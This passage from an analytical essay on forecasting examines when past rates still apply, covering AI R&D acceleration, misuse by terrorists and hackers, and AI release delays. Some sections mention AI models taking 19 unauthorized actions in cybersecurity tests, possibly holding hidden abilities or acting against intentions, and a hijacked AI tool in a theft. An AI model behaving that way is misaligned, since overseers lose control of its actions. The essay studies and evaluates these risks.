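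Evidence from whole companies is harder to interpret. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links self-improvement to faster releases. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

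AI can also be a major factor in recent gains without making progress any faster than before. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, and progress without AI would have slowed to 80 percent of its old pace. If AI raises that pace by a quarter, the two effects cancel out, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The rate of progress alone isn't enough to tell this case from one in which AI made no difference. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to stress how much his company's AI can do.

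The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to internal data. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

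Under the group's own forecasting model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance, even with the settings of its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. The group now thinks an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group looked into why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

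Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is right, extending it assumes that no other constraint will start to limit progress, and research judgment might. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that required judgment. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading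 philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a computer can't check whether a research direction was a good choice.

Studies of ordinary work have found similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculated that the task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those that AI handled with 80 percent reliability at OpenAI, and 41 times those it handled at Google.

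A quantity that is 33 times smaller can still double every few months, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. Four months is a short period, and employees give AI different tasks as the models improve. If they hand over harder work, the measured success rate can stay flat while the models get better.

### Limits that could bind next

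Some of the speed of AI progress since 2024 may be temporary. If a company used a hundredth as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it could increase the amount for reinforcement learning a hundredfold and only double its total. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. Companies don't publish enough about how they divide their computing power for outsiders to know how close they are to this point.

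Electricity could limit the total computing power available for AI. If the electricity supply for AI grew by 40 percent a year, and chips did 40 percent more computation per unit of electricity each year, computing power could only about double annually instead of growing fourfold, however much investors were willing to spend.

Memory chips could have the same effect, since phones and computers need them too. As long as AI companies buy a small share of the supply, an analyst can project their demand without considering what phone buyers will do. Once AI companies buy a large share, they can get more memory quickly only by outbidding phone buyers.

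In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organizations outside AI companies will change more slowly and so limit how fast AI transforms society. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, and AI makes discovery four times as fast, the total falls only from 12 years to nine.

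Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as permanent. They want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster, for example by replacing some tests on people with computer simulations. A forecaster who extends today's slow pace of medical progress therefore assumes that regulators will leave the rules alone, much as a forecaster in 1948 assumed that sweet rationing would continue.

The forecasts that Todd scored fit this view. Forecasters underestimated progress on test scores, which improve inside AI companies, and were about right on employment and economic growth, which depend on how millions of firms reorganize. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of AI's effects so far, but it is weaker evidence about how fast AI companies can improve their own models, because a company that automates its research needs few outsiders to change how they work. Kapoor and colleagues doubt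 that this automation is close, partly because expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

If politics and institutions now matter more, a forecaster's past success may also be a poorer guide to future accuracy. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending technical trends. Nardo judges Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture.

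### When a safety record depends on weakness

A clean safety record can also depend on a limit. A child who has never caused a car accident may become a good driver or a terrible one, and the record is no evidence either way because the child couldn't drive. Similarly, an AI model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever it would do with more ability. If evaluators think the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous when it becomes more capable, a year without a catastrophe leaves those odds unchanged.

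In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger that its models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then addresses how likely they are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating of this risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

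For a forecaster, the reasons for a low risk rating matter more than the rating itself. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, provided that the safeguards improve too. But if the risk is low only because the models are weak, the rating becomes less reliable with each improvement.

METR's reviews of the risk that AI might automate research, and so speed up its own development, show how quickly a reason for considering a risk low can weaken. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence showed that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July as low, but it reported that those models might already have crossed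 the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic acknowledges in its report that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The company therefore needs tests that can show when a model is no longer too weak to do serious harm, especially now that this weakness is a less reliable protection. But its best tests of research ability no longer distinguish between its strongest models, because those models score near the top of them, and METR warned in May that its time-horizon estimates were unreliable above 16 hours.

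## Do past rates of misuse predict misuse with AI?

An AI model can help someone do harm even if it always does what its developer intends. To estimate how often this will happen, forecasters usually start with how often people have caused similar harm in the past. Terrorists have seldom used biological weapons, and most attempts to break into computers fail. But these rates depended on the tools and defenses of the time, and attackers change their methods when either changes.

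Accidents don't adapt to defenses. Strengthening one city's buildings doesn't make an earthquake more likely in another. But a burglar who finds one house locked may try the house next door or come back with a better tool, and both responses are forms of adversarial adaptation.

Economists usually model terrorism as a game in which the government chooses its defenses and the terrorists then choose their attacks (*The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, 2023). Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, apply the idea to two countries that face the same terrorist group. Each can push attacks onto the other by protecting itself, so both spend more on protection than they would if they decided together.

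One AI company's safeguards may shift misuse to other models in the same way. Somebody they stop can try a rival's model or one that anyone can download. The first company would record less misuse, but the total might hardly change.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

In January 1973 American airports installed metal detectors, and airports in other countries did so at about the same time. Hijackings in the United States fell sharply. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without the detectors there would have been at least 2.7 more hijackings every quarter. He concluded that the benefits far exceeded the cost, but he counted only hijackings.

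Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied whether terrorists responded to policies by switching to other types of attack. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type. Their statistical model predicted the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, so it could show whether kidnappings rose as hijackings fell. They also included a variable that switched on when a policy began, whose coefficient measured how much the policy had changed the number of attacks of each type from its usual level.

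After the detectors arrived, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, while kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Gaibulloev and Sandler report, from later versions of the analysis, that hijackings fell by just over 12 a quarter. Other hostage-taking rose by about 4 a quarter at first and just over 5 in the long run, offsetting between a third and two-fifths of the fall in hijackings. Attacks that killed or injured people rose by about 9 a quarter at first and 12 in the long run. Hijackings before 2001 usually killed few people, so the detectors may have increased casualties even while reducing hostage-taking overall.

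In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explained that terrorist groups have limited resources, as businesses do, and that when one kind of attack requires more resources they switch to a similar kind. They can also change when they attack. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British targets jumped and then dropped, but the average over the whole period stayed the same. Terrorists had apparently brought forward attacks they were already planning, as shoppers do with purchases during a tax-free weekend.

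The evidence on metal detectors depends heavily on the single date when they were introduced. Around the same time, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to punish or return hijackers, and terrorism was spreading in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to airports. Some of the apparent switch from hijacking to other attacks could therefore be coincidence.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven reasonably rigorous evaluations of policies against it. They combined the results on airport screening and found that hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined effect on all attacks was too small to distinguish from zero. These averages are rough, because the periods ranged from months to quarters and Enders and Sandler had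 worked on three of the seven evaluations.

Attackers don't always find a substitute. Gaibulloev and Sandler cite a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan in which terrorist attacks fell during the week of a strike and did not rise in neighboring districts. A forecaster therefore can't assume either that a defense merely moves attacks elsewhere or that it stops them.

### Can experts put a probability on an attack?

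In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as a group choosing a particular target. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each chain of steps and combined the result with the expected harm. Engineers use the same method, probabilistic risk assessment, to study how a nuclear reactor might fail.

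In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2008 National Research Council review, a committee of outside experts objected that DHS had treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. The committee wrote that the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input", and advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. It proposed models in which the government invests in defenses, terrorists observe them and choose the most damaging attack still open to them, and the government then limits the damage.

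Five committee members used the September 11 attacks to illustrate the problem in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of planes, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This criticism is only partly fair, since any single plan was improbable beforehand and a defender could have added up the risks of many such plans. The stronger objection is that terrorists choose targets for the damage they expect to do, so the most damaging plans are more likely than they would be if terrorists chose at random.

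DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also criticized the committee's alternative for assuming that terrorists know which attack will do the most harm. Even the US government, after ten years of work on such models, could not always predict that. DHS argued that planning against an all-knowing enemy is planning for the worst case.

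Brown and Cox (2011) continued the argument with invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. If terrorists learn which attacks experts consider most likely, they may avoid those attacks because they expect strong defenses, which would make the forecast wrong. If they instead trust the experts' ranking of which attacks would succeed, they may choose the top-ranked attack, and even a random ranking would then correctly predict their choice.

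The paper's most useful example for judging past rates has two kinds of attack, A and B, and two kinds of attacker. The defender's records show only the totals.

| | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Defender's records | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

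The defender sees that A succeeds four times as often as B and strengthens the defenses against A. But A looks more successful only because skilled attackers had mostly chosen it. Skilled and unskilled attackers both do better with B. If all 2,111 attackers switched to B, the defender would predict from the old totals that 11 percent of attacks would succeed, but 49 percent would, up from 29 percent before the defenses changed.

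Barry Ezell, who had defended the DHS approach in print, answered that analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take into account information that only the terrorists have. They also cited evidence that expert judgments of political events are slightly worse than random guesses. That claim is now too strong, since later forecasting tournaments found people who do considerably better than chance. Neither side was neutral, since Gerald Brown had sat on the committee, and the manager of the DHS assessment had written with Ezell the article that Brown and Cox attacked.

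The committee was right about the choice of defenses. If the defenses stay as they are, a single probability may be good enough for next year, as the record at Fort Knox is. But each new defense changes the probability, so an analyst comparing defenses needs a separate estimate for each, and that requires some model of how attackers choose.

DHS's best argument was that terrorists can't work out which attack would do the most harm. AI may weaken that argument by making research easier. Brown and Cox use another hypothetical case to show that the best defense can change when attackers can learn more, even if the attacks themselves stay the same. Attack B has a 60 percent chance of working and attack A a 30 percent chance. If attackers can't investigate further, they choose B, and the government should defend only against B. If they can find out in advance whether B will work, they switch to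 A whenever it won't. The government should then divide its defenses between the two, which saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 if it defends only against B.

### Attempts, success and harm

A forecaster can make a past rate of misuse more useful by splitting it into parts that AI might affect differently:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

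Suppose people make 20 attempts at some kind of attack in a decade and 5 percent succeed. The table shows how the number of successful attacks could change.

| Situation | Attempts per decade | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| AI makes success three times as likely | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| Attempts also double | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| A new defense halves the chance of success | 40 | 7.5% | 3 |

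Someone who knew only that one attack had succeeded in the past decade would forecast one more in the next. That forecast could be too low by a factor of six. In that case, a forecast that included AI's help to attackers but ignored the defense would be too high by a factor of two.

The parts also affect one another. Attempts may double because success has become more likely and people who would once have given up now think it worth trying. A visible defense may reduce attempts as well as successes. The chance of success also depends on who is trying, as the table of skilled and ordinary attackers shows. If the 20 extra attempts came from beginners who succeed only 5 percent of the time, there would be four successful attacks before the new defense instead of six.

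The third part, harm per success, matters most where losses are very uneven. If nine attacks in ten do almost nothing and the tenth does enormous damage, a forecaster can predict the number of attacks correctly and still be badly wrong about the harm.

### Biology

Parnell and colleagues noted that biological attacks have been so rare that there are few data. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, but none died. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack failed. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans.

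Mass-casualty attacks may have been rare because few people want to cause mass death, few have the skill, and the two groups seldom overlap. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 100 have the intent and 10,000 have the skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to a million people, the expected number would be 1, even if nobody became more malicious. In reality, intent and skill are unlikely to be unrelated, because people with a strong motive may set out to learn, and laboratories try to keep dangerous people out. But the example shows how attacks could stay rare for a long time because skill is scarce, a limit that AI might remove.

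Experiments on whether AI supplies that skill have had different results for written and practical work. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for people who had only the internet. In early 2026, researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, reported that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners without it.

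In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to do a series of standard laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with either AI models or only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. Those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may not have helped at all.

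The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares these results with forecasts. Superforecasters had predicted them more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology had. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, they would consider such an outbreak twice as likely. This fits a view in which about a quarter of the risk grows in proportion to beginners' success, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. The rest would come from laboratory accidents or from people who already have the skill.

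The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models and beginners doing the lab work themselves, but both conditions may soon be out of date. Models have improved greatly since then, and *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes automated laboratories that remove the need for years of hands-on training. If machines do the practical work, tests of written knowledge may become a better guide than trials like this one.

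For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median estimate fell back to 0.4 percent. Over ten years, these rates amount to risks of about 3 percent, 14 percent and 4 percent.

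Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' higher estimate therefore applied when the study came out, unless the safeguards were in place. Their estimate of how much safeguards would help is the least certain of the three. It assumes that people refused by one model can't get the same help from another, and the metal detectors are a reason to doubt that.

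The baseline of 0.3 percent is a judgment, because there is hardly any record to calculate it from. Some scientists suspect that the influenza outbreak of 1977, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. If so, there has been at least one human-caused epidemic of this size in about 80 years, a rate of more than 1 percent a year. But that outbreak would have been an accident, so it is weak evidence of how often people will try to cause an epidemic on purpose.

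### Cyberattacks

Attacks on computers are common enough that changes in their rates show up quickly. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures how long attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw that has a fix. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. Its later averages are below zero, but they also count flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed.

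A security team that still allows a month to install a fix is therefore relying on a pattern that no longer holds. But AI can't explain most of the change, because the average had fallen to five days before AI models could do much of this work. The average also covers only the flaws that attackers used, about one in twenty of those published. AI might speed up attacks on the same few flaws, or it might lead to attacks on many more of them, which would be a bigger problem.

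AI may already be making misuse easier to attempt. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers got into only a few of the organizations. Claude sometimes produced passwords that didn't work or reported stealing information that was already public.

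The PHP flaws of October 2026 show why an alarm is hard to judge afterward. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with AI models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

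Five days is a short time, and some intrusions come to light only months later. The fear may also have been justified and prompted the defenses that prevented the attacks, just as the warnings emptied the Los Angeles freeway. The case does show that AI helped the defenders find the flaws first.

Later that month hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That was about four times the $1.5 billion that the FBI says North Korea stole from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, which included sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

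If Segal is right, a forecaster who watched only for attackers with better AI would have missed this theft, because the victim's use of AI had given the thieves a new target. A forecaster who knew that fake recruitment is an established North Korean method could still have expected another attempt, but the past record was a much poorer guide to the size of the loss.

### Why keep the old rates?

Most people with access to a dangerous tool never use it to kill strangers, and AI does little to change what they want. In 2006 the director of the US National Counterproliferation Center told Congress that the key questions were what adversaries intended and could do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes his warning that focusing only on technology leads people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". A forecast based on how dangerous a new ability is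 and how many people have it will be far too high if it ignores how few of them want to use it.

Earlier forecasts of terrorism also proved too high. In December 2008 a commission that Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction forecast that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. No attack came close to the scale the commission feared. Governments may have heeded the warning, but in 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its preparations against a biological attack. By the commission's own account, then, the world had largely failed to act decisively, which makes it more likely that the forecast was too high. Still, a single forecast of a little over 50 percent is weak evidence about the next one.

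A forecast that assumes the old rate will continue can score well on accuracy and still miss changes. Brown and Cox's rejoinder quotes an evaluation of an American military system for predicting political crises. The evaluators found that simple models, which relied mostly on whether a country was already in crisis, came close to the system's target of 80 percent accuracy. Such a model will miss the start and end of every conflict, because it always predicts that the current state will continue.

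Past attempts to cause mass death are a reasonable starting point for predicting the number of future attempts, at least until success becomes visibly easier. They are a poor guide to how many attempts will succeed, because past attackers often failed for lack of skills that AI may supply. In cybersecurity, companies see enough attacks to notice within months that a rate has changed. In biology, waiting for the record to change would mean waiting for a successful attack, which could kill more people than all earlier attacks together.

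## How can a forecaster tell whether a past rate still applies?

A forecaster who waits for the record to show that a rate has changed may wait too long, and one who assumes that it has changed may throw away good evidence. Haavelmo's point about the car and the banks applies here too, since no formal test can settle the matter in advance. But a forecaster can work through these steps before relying on a past rate:

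1. Write down exactly what the rate counted, and which rules and limits applied at the time.
2. List the people who could respond to whatever has changed since, and what each would gain or lose by responding.
3. Ask whether the change will last, whether those people can see it, and whether it is larger than the ups and downs on record. (Leeper and Zha's modesty statistic makes this last comparison for interest rates.)
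4. Look for early signs of a response, especially ones that cost somebody something.
5. Estimate one rate in case the old pattern holds and another in case it has changed, and weight them by how likely each case is.
6. If readers can affect the outcome, publish a separate forecast for each thing they might do.
7. Write down which results would show that the adjustment was wrong, and by what date.

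If nobody has a reason to respond, or nobody can see the change, the forecaster can stop early and use the old rate.

### Will the developer delay its next model?

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster wants to know the chance that a developer will delay a particular frontier model for safety reasons. The published figures on delays measure different things. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organization GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. It found that 11 percent reached the European Union later than the United States or never, but that count excludes any model that its developer held back everywhere. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found in the EU and Britain mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to causes such as limited computing power.

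Forecasts of pauses also vary with the definition of a pause. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) stood at 2.5 percent in mid-2025. It required a company to pause all training runs above a certain size before 2026. In June 2026, traders on the exchange Kalshi put the chance of a pause before 2027 at 13 percent, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Kalshi's rules count a pause in any AI research at any of four companies. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks, which seems to meet Kalshi's definition but not Metaculus's.

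The forecaster could count a delay only when a developer publicly says it has put off a model's release by at least two weeks because of a safety or security risk. OpenAI's postponement of an open model in July 2025, which OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) describes, would probably count. Anthropic's delay in pretraining would not, because the company had given no release date. Models like Claude Mythos Preview are less clear. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The forecaster has to decide whether such limited releases are delays before starting to count.

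Suppose the count comes to 2 delays in 40 earlier releases, or 5 percent. This number and those that follow are illustrative, but the circumstances are real. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The old rate therefore comes from years when OpenAI's strictest rule never applied.

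The developer has the most to gain or lose. By delaying, it loses revenue and perhaps its lead, but it may avoid an accident. It can also gain by calling an ordinary delay a safety measure, or by hiding a real safety problem to avoid alarming customers. The number of announced safety delays could therefore rise without any change in how careful companies are.

Some evidence suggests a lasting change. OpenAI delayed Astra in August, and in late September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems saying this version "didn't quite meet the bar." CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend its own delay past January. But OpenAI restarted its large paused run on August 28, and Axios' *OpenAI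 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

If companies released ten frontier models in those months, the old rate would produce two or more delays about 9 percent of the time. The two Astra delays are therefore unusual, but they don't prove that the rate has changed. They also came from one company during a single run of incidents, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

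Some signs of a response require more of companies than others. The frontier companies have signed a joint letter on pacing, which required little of them. Moving researchers from improving models to making them safe requires more, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is doing this. Amodei writes that the company has also begun to work with outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which would make it harder to quietly release a model with a known problem. However, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings.

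Suppose the forecaster concludes that there is a 70 percent chance that the old pattern holds, with a delay rate of 5 percent, and a 30 percent chance that practice has changed and the rate is now 30 percent. Then

chance of a delay = 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 3.5% + 9% = 12.5%

Almost three-quarters of the total comes from the less likely case. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Chance of a delay |
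|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Chance that practice has changed is 10% | 7.5% |
| Chance that practice has changed is 50% | 17.5% |
| New rate is 15% | 8% |
| New rate is 60% | 21.5% |
| Old rate is 1% | 9.7% |
| Old rate is 17% | 20.9% |

The last two rows use the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with 2 delays in 40 releases. Uncertainty about the old rate matters about as much here as uncertainty about whether it still applies. An unlikely third case can also matter. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Congress soon requires government approval before a release, which would delay 80 percent of models. If the chance of the old pattern falls to 65 percent to make room for this case, the forecast rises to about 16 percent.

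A 12.5 percent rate is fine for forecasting one model but misleading for several, because the true rate is probably either about 5 percent or about 30 percent. Applying 12.5 percent to each of the next ten models gives a 12 percent chance of three or more delays. Calculating the chance separately under each rate, then averaging the two results by how likely each rate is, gives 19 percent.

If the developer or a regulator will read the forecast, a different split is more useful. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the developer rates the model Critical, a 35 percent chance of delay if it does, and a 5 percent chance of delay if it doesn't. The total is again 12.5 percent, but a developer that reads "35 percent if you rate it Critical" learns the likely source of a delay and can start on the safeguards earlier. These are conditional forecasts, like the two for the evacuation.

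Finally, the forecaster can calculate in advance how the next results should change the estimate. A delay is six times as likely if practice has changed as if it hasn't, so one more delay would raise the probability of a change from 30 to 72 percent. The forecast probability of a delay for the following model would then rise to about 23 percent. One release on schedule would lower the probability of a change only to 24 percent. After seven releases on schedule in a row, it would be below 5 percent, and the forecaster should go back to roughly the old rate. These figures assume that each result is independent, so several delays after one accident should count for less.

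### Does an AI catastrophe have a base rate?

Developers release enough models for a forecaster to count delays in their release, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

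A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, but nobody knows how the frequency of small AI incidents relates to that of large ones. Developers also change their safeguards after each incident, which can change how often later ones occur, whereas recording asteroid impacts doesn't affect their frequency.

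Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

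Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy doesn't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

That figure overstates the problem because it is based on the two forecasters answering different questions and on all of their forecasts, most of which are identical in quality. A better check is to look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent. If those forecasts are right, 10 out of 1,000 such events should happen, but only about 5 would, because the true probabilities average half a percent. This weakens the objection about scoring, though a thousand rare events is still a long record.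 The objection about reference classes remains, because a forecaster who did well on coups and floods might do badly on AI.

Forecasters who disagree reply that people can't avoid judging the risk, and that numbers at least make the judgment clear. If two people both call a risk "very unlikely," one may mean 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. Governments also have to plan for other events with almost no precedent, such as nuclear war. Forecasters add that changes in a probability can be informative too. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, about two weeks before the invasion. But wars are common enough to have a reference class, and events soon showed who was right, so that example is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction.

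A commenter on the essay made a better objection, that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction also requires some estimate of that risk. They answer such objections by arguing that governments need a justification that reasonable people can accept before limiting anyone's freedom, so those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks the harm would be irreversible could reasonably put the burden on the developers.

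Another commenter raised a problem close to the one Lucas identified. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity is low partly because people would try to deflect it, but that is no reason to stop preparing. It is clear what doing nothing about an asteroid means, but a forecast for AI "without safety work" is hard to define, since companies try to make their models controllable partly because customers want that. A government therefore can't tell from a single probability of extinction how much a particular policy would help.

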